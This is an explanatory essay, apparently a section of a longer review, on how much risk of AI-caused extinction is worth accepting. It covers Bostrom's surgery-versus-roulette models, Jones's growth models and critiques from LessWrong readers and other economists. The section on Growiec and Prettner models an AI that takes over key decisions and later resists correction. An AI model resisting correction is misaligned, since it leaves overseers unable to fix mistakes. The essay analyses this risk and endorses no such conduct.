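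Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that governments could also lose the ability to restrain AI by passing a point of no return in its development without recognizing it. Barnett recommends measures that would keep restraint possible later and require relatively little sacrifice now. These measures should appeal to Omar as well as Ruth. He wants superintelligence much sooner than she does, but if the AI risk is 10% and falling by 10% a year, he also needs someone to be able to hold it back for eleven years.

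## Arguments from the lives of people alive today

On a person-affecting view, ordinary mortality is the main danger in a world without advanced AI, and Ruth and Omar agree about it. In his 2026 paper on superintelligence, Bostrom calculates how much AI risk existing people should accept, and how long they should wait for that risk to fall, if they care only about the length and quality of their own lives. Many of the risk levels he finds acceptable on this assumption are far above 10%.

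### Surgery or Russian roulette

Several writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, which anyone can safely refuse to play. Bostrom instead compares it to surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, who has no safe option. Without surgery, the small daily risk of a fatal heart attack adds up, and the patient can expect to live only a few more months. The operation carries a much larger immediate risk of death, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years of better health. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

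Whether and when to operate depends on how much longer and better the patient's life would be afterward, how the patient feels about risk, and whether a more skillful surgeon might become available. Bostrom's models add these considerations one at a time. A failed surgery differs from a superintelligence that kills everyone because the patient's children and the rest of the world carry on. A strictly person-affecting calculation counts human extinction as eight billion deaths and nothing more, and many of the paper's critics object to this.

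### Launching now or never

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that without it, the average person has 40 years left, roughly the gap between global life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). He also assumes that with it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. He considers this conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent many of the accidents, infections and suicides that kill young people.

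If an immediate launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it gives people an expected (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years. This is more than 40 years as long as

*x* < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

Even with a 90% chance of immediate death, average remaining life expectancy would be 140 years, because people who survived would live about another 1,400 years on average.

The general formula also allows for better lives. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. At a constant death rate, life expectancy is one divided by the rate, so launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

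*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀).

| Years left after a successful launch | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The second row describes a superintelligence that adds only 20 years of life, perhaps because it cures many diseases but cannot stop aging. The threshold is then about 33%, so the 10% risk that many researchers assign to AI would still be acceptable.

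The risk in this model is the probability that AI kills everyone, which is narrower than p(doom) as defined above. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might take control and leave people alive. Bostrom therefore says the highest tolerable probability of misaligned superintelligence could be even higher than 97%, and plausibly as high as 100% on his assumptions. Someone who considers permanent loss of control a catastrophe even if people survive would have to change his thresholds before using them.

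### When waiting is possible

A patient can also postpone the operation until a better surgeon is available. In Bostrom's timing model, safety research again reduces the AI risk *r* at a constant rate δ, while people go on dying at the rate *m*₀. If the launch happens *T* years from now, the average person can expect to live another

*E*(*T*) = (1 − exp(−*m*₀*T*)) / *m*₀ + exp(−*m*₀*T*) × (1 − *r*(*T*)) / *m*₁

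years. The first part is the time lived before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by life expectancy afterward.

The best launch date again balances the cost and benefit of waiting slightly longer. The cost is the chance of dying in the meantime, which would forfeit the long life that a successful launch offers: *m*₀(1 − *r*)/*m*₁ expected years for each year of waiting. One benefit is a safer launch, worth δ*r*/*m*₁ years. The other is the year of ordinary life itself. Setting the cost equal to the benefits gives a threshold of

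*r* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + δ).

With 40 years left, *m*₀ is 0.025 and *m*₁ is about 0.0007. If the AI risk falls by 10% of its value each year, δ is about 0.105 and the threshold is about 19%. At an AI risk of 30%, the average person loses about 25 expected years of life by waiting another year and gains 45. At a risk of 10%, they lose 32 and gain only 16.

If safety research makes no progress, δ is zero and the threshold returns to 97%. The option to wait therefore lowers the acceptable risk more than any change to the first model except removing most of the added lifespan. The table shows the threshold for several rates of progress, and how long people should wait from different starting risks.

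| AI risk falls each year by | Threshold | Start at 5% | Start at 20% | Start at 50% | Start at 80% | Start at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | 69% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
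| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The waiting times match the paper's except in the 31-year cell, where the paper has 14.3 years. A reader pointed out the error on LessWrong, a forum where Bostrom also posted the paper, and Bostrom's formula gives 31.4 years. The longest waits occur when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow but not negligible. Fast progress soon reduces the risk, and waiting achieves little when there is almost no progress.

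The threshold resembles λ/(λ + δ), the threshold for someone who cares only about humanity's survival, but it uses an individual's death rate instead of the background risk to humanity. This brings Ruth and Omar almost into agreement. If each adds their own estimate of catastrophic risk to the ordinary death rate, and AI would remove that risk, her threshold is about 19% and his is about 21%. Their dispute over the catastrophe hardly matters here because ordinary causes are much more likely than a global catastrophe to kill any given person.

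But the model's death rate of 2.5% a year is too high for the near future. It assumes a constant rate and a remaining life expectancy of 40 years, whereas real death rates are low for most of life and rise steeply at the end. Bostrom's own count of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8% of the world's population a year. That rate lowers the threshold from 19% to about 6%, so people facing a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year should wait several years instead of eight months. The threshold would rise as the people now alive grew older, but the constant rate still makes short delays look about three times as deadly as they are.

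### Discounting, better lives and caution

The 97% figure also depends on valuing a year of life a thousand years from now as much as a year of life today. Bostrom calculates the now-or-never threshold for people who discount the future by 3% a year. For them, the 1,400-year life is worth about 33 undiscounted years and the 40-year life 18, which lowers the threshold from 97% to 44%.

Discounting delays launch slightly when safety research is fast and by decades when it is slow. If the AI risk falls by 10% a year, discounting lengthens the wait from eight months to 2.6 years for a starting risk of 20%, and from 9.4 to 11.3 years for a starting risk of 50%. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, people facing a starting risk of 50% should wait 29 years rather than launch immediately. At a starting risk of 80%, they should wait 76 years rather than 14, and most of them would die before the 76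 years were over.

A better life after the launch raises the risk that people should accept. If that life is twice as good as life today, the discounted threshold at 10% annual progress rises from 15% to 25%, so people facing a 20% risk should launch at once. But even an infinitely good life would raise the threshold only to 34%. People can enjoy that life only if they survive until the launch and the launch succeeds, and above 34%, waiting makes it more likely that both happen. A better future therefore cannot justify an arbitrarily high risk as long as waiting makes the launch safer.

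Most people also value extra years less when they already expect to have many. Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. He models this by raising the total of discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power of 0.74, a typical figure in health economics. If life is twice as good after the launch and the risk falls by 10% a year, this adjustment lengthens the optimal wait from zero to 1.1 years when the risk starts at 20%, and from 6.7 to 8.4 years when it starts at 50%. People who start at 50% would still launch at a risk of 21%.

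These preferences are only mildly cautious. Without discounting, someone who holds them and has 40 years left would accept a coin flip between immediate death and about 102 more years of life. Anyone who would refuse that bet should accept less AI risk than the model allows. The health-economics estimates also presumably come from choices about ordinary lifespans, so they may be a poor guide to how people value centuries of life.

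### A pause just before launch

So far safety research has improved at a steady rate, but Bostrom expects it to speed up once a system capable of becoming superintelligent exists, because researchers can then probe the real system and use it to help with their work. He assumes the risk falls by 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% over the next year, 5 or 10% a year for five years after that, and 2% a year from then on.

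Suppose the system is available today and the slower rate of 5% applies in the five-year phase. If the starting risk is 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, which lowers the risk to about 26%. The best pause is also 1.3 years for a starting risk of 20%, but 6.3 years for 80%. It often ends exactly when one of the assumed phases does, so the paper's case for a brief pause depends a good deal on its assumption that safety research would make most of its gains early. The paper gives plausible reasons for this assumption but no measurements.

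If people could also control how soon the system arrives, they should often hurry to build it and then pause before launching it, which Bostrom summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the system is five years away and the starting risk is 20%, the best plan in the model is to build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years earlier than expected. At a starting risk of 80%, hurrying no longer helps, and people should wait the full five years and then pause for another 2.2 years.

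Testing can make the pause more useful. In one version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is when it arrives, and its risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. These tests can expose a very dangerous system but can rarely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

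Testing lets people launch early if the system keeps passing and late if it keeps failing, instead of choosing a fixed launch date. When the system is available today and progress in the five-year phase is 5% a year, testing extends the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. With 10% progress, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the average risk, from 15.4% to 16.9%. People are better off on average in both cases, but only if whoever controls the launch is willing to act on a failed test.

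### If medicine improves without superintelligence

The baseline in these models is mainly a forecast about medicine. If doctors halved the death rate without superintelligence, the threshold in the basic timing model would fall from 19% to 10%. If they lowered it to that of a healthy 20-year-old, the threshold would be zero, because superintelligence could add no years of life.

In that case, launching eventually is still best in the fuller model, where superintelligence also makes life better, but people can wait longer. For the system available today, with the slower research schedule, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years at a starting risk of 50%, and from 6.3 to 18 years at 80%. With a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%, the pauses are 15 and 34 years, respectively. If death rates doubled instead, perhaps because weaker AI had made war or bioterrorism more likely, the pause at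 80% would shrink to 2.6 years.

Bostrom adds that people could take a medical breakthrough into account before it happened. If they became confident that aging would slow by 90% within five years, they might reasonably delay superintelligence for 50 years, because the risk of dying during that wait would be no greater than the risk of dying in less than ten years at present.

Bostrom does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. A reader on LessWrong considered this a serious omission in a paper that models the progress of safety research in detail. The reader argued that if medicine has a good chance of saving people now in their thirties anyway, they do not face a choice between superintelligence and certain death. Bostrom replied that progress against aging would justify a longer wait, but that it has been slow so far. He hoped that AI short of superintelligence might speed it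 up, and saw this as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible.

Other readers proposed cryonics, the preservation of dead bodies at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them later. If it works, people who die during a pause might still benefit from superintelligence, so waiting would do less harm. Bostrom thought there was a decent chance that existing methods preserve people well enough, but noted that almost nobody signs up.

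### The old, the sick and the poor

The best launch date for the average person may suit very few actual people. Someone old or ill might have about a 10% risk of dying each year. If the AI risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, this person should want to launch once it reaches their threshold of 48%, in about four months. If they waited the 9.4 years that suit the average person, they would have only about a 40% chance of living to see the launch.

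By contrast, a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has a risk of death as low as Bostrom expects superintelligence to make it, so waiting doesn't reduce their life expectancy until they grow older. If they care only about lifespan, they should want to wait as long as the launch keeps getting safer. Different generations therefore have conflicting interests, which the average doesn't show.

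Bostrom argues that people with a poor quality of life should also prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and more to gain. He adds that the case for speed is stronger on a *prioritarian* view, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. On average, people in poor countries have fewer years left to lose than people in rich countries, even though they are younger, because their lives are so much shorter.

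This argument assumes that the poor would receive the new medicine. A LessWrong reader questioned this, since the rich might keep the medicine for themselves. If only one person in a hundred gained a 1,400-year life and everyone else still had 40 years, average life expectancy would be about 54 years and the now-or-never threshold would fall from 97% to 25%. The people excluded would face the risk without gaining any years. Bostrom sets aside most questions about who would benefit, so his claim about the poor is weaker than his claim about the old, who would at least urgently need any treatment they could get.

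The result for the old depends on whether extra years are worth as much to them as to the young. Bostrom describes a "full cup" view, on which dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. If so, the young would have the most to lose from a failed launch, and the best launch date would be significantly later. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that people may find extra years in old age unappealing only because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

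Family ties complicate these conflicts, because grandparents may want to delay advanced AI for their grandchildren's sake, while grandchildren may want to hurry it for their grandparents' sake. Bostrom thinks these effects roughly cancel out.

### What the models leave out

The paper covers only what Bostrom calls "mundane" considerations. It excludes possible future people, the moral status of digital minds, and more exotic possibilities such as extraterrestrials or our living in a simulation. Its models also include no outcome worse than death. A reader on LessWrong pointed out that a superintelligence might obey a few powerful people and help them hold everyone else in permanent servitude. This could happen even if the AI worked as its owners intended, and long lives would make it worse. Any appreciable chance of such an outcome would lower all the thresholds.

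Bostrom also warns that in the models someone can choose the launch date, but in reality nobody has that much control. A pause that comes too early might achieve nothing and make people less willing to pause when it matters. An exemption for national security could move AI development into the military, and a ban could drive it into secret programs or less cooperative countries. A pause could also go on too long if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, since each new group would have its own reasons to wait.

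He worries least about a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead over competitors, because it ends when they catch up. But he notes that that lead is now only a few months, much shorter than most of the pauses in his models. A government moratorium could last longer, and an international ban longer still, but he thinks each brings a greater risk of never ending.

For these reasons, he says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He also softened his claim that people will live longer on average if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, calling it "clear" in the version on his own website but only "plausible" in the LessWrong version.

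### Disputes over the 97% figure

Many critics accept the arithmetic but worry about how people will use it. In the LessWrong discussion, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit predicted that people would treat a narrow calculation as general support for speeding up AI. Bostrom conceded this was plausible, but said that staying "on message" had never been his strength and that trying harder might spoil whatever value his work had.

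Another reader objected to the 97% figure. In the now-or-never model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the certain killing monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble is worse, because it would probably leave no survivors to have children.

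Bostrom replied that the model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy, and that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" on this basis would be highly misleading. He also saw a moral difference between deliberately killing people in a lottery and allowing technology to progress. The reader answered that the objection also applies to the more careful models. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, launching is still the better choice in the basic timing model when the risk is 32%.

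Someone who decided to launch would be knowingly exposing everyone to the risk, which is more than standing aside while technology progresses, so the reply about deliberate killing is not much help to them. The paper does not discuss whether people would have to consent.

### Whether people care only about their own lives

Kulveit also objected that the calculation leaves out much of what people want. People want their children to be happy and the world to continue, and they may want to live in a world they understand. A decision based only on years of life ignores the patient's own wishes about the surgery. Bostrom answered that he had considered people's concern for their families, and that the wish for humanity to survive belongs in the impersonal analysis he had set aside. He also thought AI could help people understand the world, which is already largely mysterious to them.

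A person-affecting view could count the preference of someone alive today who wants humanity to survive. The paper's high thresholds depend on the assumption that only existing people matter and on the narrower assumption that those people care only about the length and quality of their own lives.

Even a modest concern for humanity's survival can outweigh the person-affecting case for haste, because waiting a decade longer than the selfish optimum reduces existing people's life expectancy relatively little. A reader reran the basic timing model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the purely selfish choice is to wait eight months, which gives an expected 1,120 more years of life. Waiting 11 years still gives 1,008, and by then the AI risk has fallen to about 6%, a third of what it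 would be under the selfish plan. People willing to give up half their life expectancy would wait at least 28 years in every case that Bostrom's first timing table covers.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom doubts that most people would recognize their own preferences in the paper he criticizes. He expects that people asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000 would find the question absurd and would not name even 1%. He thinks imposing a 95% risk of death on them for their own good would be an ugly form of paternalism, even if they misunderstand their own interests.

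### Whether the person-affecting premise decides the answer

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that the paper's assumptions guarantee its conclusion. If humanity should gamble as much as necessary to make the present generation immortal, and only AI can do that, he said, then humanity should obviously gamble on AI. He added that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality, which might have led to extinction long ago.

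Bostrom replied that the paper's subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*, shows that its scope is limited. He regards the person-affecting view as one part of a more plausible position and would not defend it as the whole of morality, but he thinks it useful to study complicated moral questions one part at a time. He had already written several papers from the impersonal perspective. He thinks governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live, since they spend far more on current citizens and leave large debts to later generations.

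Habryka agreed that governments do not weigh everyone equally, but pointed out that caring less about future people is different from not minding if humanity dies out after everyone alive has had a happy life. Bostrom's evidence about public spending supports only the claim that governments care less about future people. The difference matters in practice because even a modest concern for the future can delay the launch by a decade.

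Haggstrom also objects to the order in which Bostrom has taken up the two perspectives. Bostrom can answer charges of recklessness by saying that he was exploring only one perspective, but he chose to publish that one now and leave the other for a future that may never come. Haggstrom fears that the paper will encourage people who already want to race ahead, such as Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. This worry is more about the paper's influence than its accuracy. Bostrom's earlier work makes the opposite case at length, but people who read only the 2026 paper will not see it.

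Some readers found the person-affecting approach more convincing than the alternative. One went further than Bostrom and argued that if more than 10^23 possible future people each receive significant weight, the billions alive today count for almost nothing. This reader called any morality with that result "ghastly" and thought that governments would gravely harm living people if they delayed cures by pausing AI. Others called a delayed cure a lost benefit instead of a harm. That distinction affects who has to justify themselves, but someone who dies without the cure loses the same number of years either way.

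The same reader admitted that the case for speeding up AI depends largely on the risk being low. Another reader defended person-affecting views as a sincere form of altruism but wanted a pause, partly because they put the risk of catastrophe well above 50%. In the basic timing model, a starting risk of 80% that falls by 10% a year justifies waiting almost 14 years, even for people who care only about their own lives.

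## Economic models of growth, death rates and extinction risk

Bostrom's models account for how long people live and how good each year is. Economists have similarly asked how large a risk of AI killing everyone is worth taking for the chance that it makes everyone much richer. Their answers range from almost none to more than 90%. Much of that range comes from how they value extra wealth, and from what they assume would happen to incomes and death rates without AI.

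### Trading growth against survival

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes consumption per person grow by 10% for each year it runs. Each year also carries a 1% risk of human extinction. A *social planner*, an imaginary decision-maker who maximizes everyone's expected welfare, chooses how long to run it. When the planner switches it off, growth stops and people keep their new standard of living forever. (*American Economic Review: Insights* published the paper in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*.)

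To compare growth with survival, the planner needs to know how much consumption a year of life is worth. American estimates value preventing a 40-year-old's death at about $10 million, or $250,000 for each remaining year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

Let *g* be the growth rate with AI, *h* the yearly risk of extinction, and *v* the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Running the AI for another year raises consumption by *g* and costs *h* × *v*. The planner should therefore run it until

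*v* = *g* / *h*.

At a risk of 1% a year, the cost starts at 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. As people grow richer, their lives become more valuable relative to further consumption, and the planner stops using the AI when *v* reaches 10. At a risk of 2% a year, the cost starts at 12%, so the planner never switches the AI on.

How soon *v* reaches 10 depends on *risk aversion*, which in these models measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With a risk aversion of 1, known as log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. With a risk aversion of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and with 3, a quarter as much.

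| Risk aversion | Years of AI at 1% risk a year | Consumption multiplied by | Total extinction risk | Years of AI at 2% risk a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% | 0 |

In Jones's model, if AI carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, a planner with log utility accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction overall in exchange for a 55-fold rise in living standards. If the yearly risk is 2%, the same planner accepts no risk at all. The planner's choice changes at about 1.7% a year. Jones made up the 1% and 2% figures for illustration, and nobody knows the real risk precisely enough to say whether it is above or below 1.7%.

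More cautious planners accept less risk because their utility is *bounded*, meaning that consumption can't raise it above a certain ceiling. With a risk aversion of 2, if death scores 0 and the average American's life today scores 6, a life with infinite wealth would score only 7. Nobody with these preferences should accept more than a one-in-seven chance of death for infinite wealth, even if the alternative was no growth at all. Log utility has no ceiling, so enough wealth can compensate for almost any risk.

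Poorer people should be more willing to accept risk from AI, since extra consumption is worth more to them. For someone with half the average American's consumption and a risk aversion of 2, a year of life is worth only 2.5 years of consumption. At 1% risk a year, this person would want to run the AI for about 11 years and accept a total risk of 11%, compared with 4% for the average American.

### When AI also lowers death rates

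Jones's fuller model compares launching AI now with never launching it. Without AI, there is no risk of extinction, consumption grows by 2% a year, and each person has a 1% chance of dying every year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. Launching AI carries a one-off risk of killing everyone immediately. If people survive, consumption either grows by 10% a year or, in an extreme case that Jones calls a singularity, becomes infinite at once. AI may also halve the death rate, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years.

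The table gives the acceptable-risk threshold for each case.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

For a planner with a risk aversion of 2, halving the death rate raises the highest acceptable extinction risk about sixfold, while making everyone infinitely rich instead of much richer hardly changes it. This is because the ceiling on utility limits the gains from wealth but not the gains from extra years of life. Extra years are also measured in the same units as the potential loss, since a person loses the same remaining years whether cancer or AI kills them.

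The thresholds of roughly 25 to 30% follow from a short calculation. Jones discounts future welfare by 1% a year, in addition to the 1% death rate. At this combined rate of 2%, a constant stream of welfare is worth 50 years of present welfare. If the death rate halves, the combined rate falls to 1.5% and the stream is worth about 67 years. A 25% risk of losing 67 years leaves an expected 50, the same as without AI. For a cautious planner, the benefit of growth raises the threshold by a few percentage points at most.

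This result supports the argument from personal death without relying on the very long lives in Bostrom's models. But like those models, it treats a 10% chance of human extinction as being as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, which would lower the thresholds.

If AI brings only wealth, giving more weight to future generations lowers the highest extinction risk people would accept. But if AI also halves the death rate, giving them more weight can raise this limit, because every future generation would live longer and those gains would count for more. In that case, with infinite consumption and a risk aversion of 2, reducing the discount rate from 1% to −0.45% raises the limit from 30% to 91%. (The rate can be negative because it is net of births, which add people whose welfare counts.)

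Part of this increase comes from holding the birth rate constant, so that fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. In another example, where the same number of people are born each year and the planner does not discount, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50%.

Even 50% looks surprisingly high in light of *Astronomical Waste*, but Bostrom was weighing a delay in that paper, whereas refusing AI in Jones's model means nobody ever gets its benefits. Jones says delaying may be better if it makes AI safer, and that his calculations apply once the risk cannot fall any further.

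### How the world without AI changes the threshold

In Jones's simple model, the economy stops growing when the planner turns off the AI. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, a commentary and extension, lets it keep growing by 2% a year. This ordinary growth gives people some of what AI would have given them, without the risk, so the planner has less reason to run the AI. With 10% growth under AI and a yearly extinction risk of 1%, a planner with nearly log utility runs the AI for 15 years instead of 37, which reduces the total extinction risk from about 31% to 14%. Planners with a risk aversion of 2 or more no longer run it at all.

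Jones's fuller model already includes 2% growth without AI, but its other assumptions about the baseline matter at least as much. The next table shows the effect of changing them one at a time, using Jones's formula with a risk aversion of 2 and 10% growth after a successful launch. The rows for Ruth and Omar add their estimates of the risk of catastrophe without AI, and assume that a successful AI removes that risk.

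| World without AI | AI only raises growth | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Jones's assumptions | 4.9% | 29% |
| No economic growth | 12% | 34% |
| 1% risk of catastrophe per century (Ruth) | 5.4% | 29% |
| 30% risk of catastrophe per century (Omar) | 20% | 40% |
| Medicine halves the death rate anyway | 4.3% | 4.3% |

If AI only makes people richer and safer from other catastrophes, Ruth should refuse a 10% risk and Omar should accept it, as they did under the simple rule. If AI also halves the death rate, both should accept. But if medicine would have halved the death rate without AI, the threshold falls from 29% to 4.3%. This is slightly lower than if AI had no effect on health, because people with longer lives have more to lose. For a cautious planner, the forecast for medicine therefore matters more than the forecast for the economy.

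Houlden also considers a six-month pause that lowers AI's yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, assuming AI brings 30% growth. Pausing raises welfare only when risk aversion is low and either the planner discounts the future very little or the pause achieves the larger reduction. In the other cases, delaying growth reduces welfare more than the added safety increases it. The effect of pausing on the value of the future ranges from a loss of about 0.4% to a gain of about 3%.

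In the original results, cautious planners who could choose the length of the pause should not pause at all. In 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code behind those results and said that correcting it made a pause worthwhile in some cases where it had not been before.

### Why another model gives a threshold of 0.28%

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much more cautious conclusion. They study *transformative AI*, which can do every economically valuable job better than humans. They expect it to take over the most important decisions, because waiting for humans to decide would slow growth. Without a takeover, the economy grows by 1.75% a year and AI poses no risk of extinction. After a successful takeover, the economy might grow by 30% a year, but an AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone.

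Their main case uses a risk aversion of 1.5 and discounts the future by 3% a year, so the planner should accept at most a 0.28% risk of immediate extinction. With log utility, the threshold is 45%, not far from Jones's 35%. With a risk aversion of 2, it is about 0.001%, or one in 87,000, compared with Jones's 4.9%.

Most of this gap comes from how the models value life. Risk aversion alone cannot explain it, since Growiec and Prettner find a lower threshold with a risk aversion of 1.5 than Jones does with 3. To match American estimates, Jones chooses a utility scale on which a year of life is worth six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at the minimum consumption needed to survive, and their published thresholds imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With a risk aversion of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption,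 or roughly $17 million at $40,000 a year.

In Growiec and Prettner's model, the threshold would be about 16% instead of 0.28% if a year of life were worth six years of consumption, as it is in Jones's model. They call their risk aversion realistic, and it is within the range that economists usually estimate. But it makes the value of life in their model far higher than economists usually estimate, so the 0.28% threshold is weak evidence about how much risk people would accept for growth. Growiec and Prettner warn that the application of standard preferences over consumption to human extinction is largely unexplored.

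The model usefully includes dangers that appear after launch. An AI might start with good goals but resist correction when circumstances change or people discover a mistake. If this would cause extinction after 50 years, the planner in the main case accepts at most a 1.2% chance of it. If extinction risk keeps rising as consumption grows, and the AI does nothing to reduce it, the planner should never develop the AI.

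But the same planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. At a 3% discount rate, everything after that date accounts for only about 0.28% of the value of the future. Someone who holds an impersonal view and does not discount future lives would reject both this conclusion and the discount rate behind the 0.28% threshold.

The main case also leaves out nuclear war, pandemics and other background risks. Growiec and Prettner point out that including them would change only the discount rate, as long as AI does not affect them. If AI would remove them, the threshold rises from 0.28% to 0.6% with Ruth's background risk and to 11% with Omar's. Omar could then narrowly accept a 10% risk even in this model, almost entirely because AI would prevent other catastrophes. If the economy would stop growing without AI, the threshold would rise only to about 0.4%.

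Growiec and Prettner would dispute Omar's estimate of 30% a century, which would give humanity only about 280 years on average. They think humanity could expect to survive natural dangers for at least a few hundred thousand years, and that nuclear and biological weapons shorten this by perhaps a factor of 10 or 100, which still leaves thousands of years. They add that AI might increase the background risk, for example by designing deadly pathogens or making nuclear escalation more likely.

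### Whether faster growth shortens a dangerous period

Assuming that a world without AI faces no risk of extinction makes that world look too safe. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) assume instead that existing technology is already dangerous. If technology stopped advancing, the yearly risk would stay above zero, and a catastrophe would eventually be certain. They compare this to returning to the world of 1924 again and again. The yearly risk might have been lower then, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century each time.

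In the simplest model, the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. Faster progress does not change which levels humanity passes through, but it shortens the time spent at each. Suppose the risk is 0.2% a year until humanity reaches a safe level of technology, which would take 100 years. The chance of getting there is about 82%. If progress is twice as fast, it takes 50 years and the chance rises to about 90%. Faster progress improves the odds even if the yearly risk rises before it falls. If no safe level exists, humanity is doomed however fast technology advances.

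Richer people may also choose to buy more safety. In a version of the model where technology always makes the world more dangerous, a planner can give up consumption to reduce the risk. At first people are poor and the planner mostly accepts the danger. Later, extra consumption adds little to their welfare while their lives have become more valuable, so the planner spends heavily on safety. The risk rises and then falls, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the theory that pollution increases and then decreases as countries grow richer. The risk falls fast enough only if their planner has strongly diminishing returns to wealth. The same preferences make Jones's planner reluctant to gamble on AI for growth.

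This is an economic reason to expect a time of perils. Thorstad, who doubts that the danger will end, objected to an earlier draft because it made consumption the source of the risk. According to Harris's *Summary* (2023) of his paper, he thinks the main risks come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the current model, where technology is the source, avoids this criticism. A reader raised an objection that is harder to answer in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the early work, arguing that countries may develop dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. Wealth would then do little to reduce the risk unless governments also learned to cooperate.

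The result also requires all technologies to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if dangerous technology accelerates while safety measures improve at their old pace, humanity's chance of long-term survival can fall from a positive number to zero. A rush to build AI could easily be uneven in this way. A ban on advanced AI would also be uneven. It would not stop all technological progress, since researchers could still develop vaccines and better ways to detect disease. A world without advanced AI may therefore become safer with time, and the conclusion that catastrophe is certain under permanent stagnation does not apply to it.

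Much of the danger from AI is also a transition risk, and the simplest model leaves out the option to wait until the launch is safer. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suspected that the case for speeding through the danger fails if the danger peaks high enough. It does fail if humanity can pause before the peak and use the time to lower that peak.

In the abstract of a revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) criticize other models for assuming that stagnation is perfectly safe. They conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is usually above zero and may be high. This is a good objection to using a risk-free baseline. However, it supports only some technological growth in general, and doesn't provide a threshold for acceptable risk when launching a particular AI.

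### Spending to reduce the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will arrive and make people richer whatever the planner does, so he drops the choice between AI and no AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. Someone whose life is valued at $10 million should be willing to pay $100,000, more than a year's US economic output per person, to avoid a 1% risk of death. Spread over two decades, that comes to about 5% of output a year. For comparison, Jones estimates that the US effectively gave up 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

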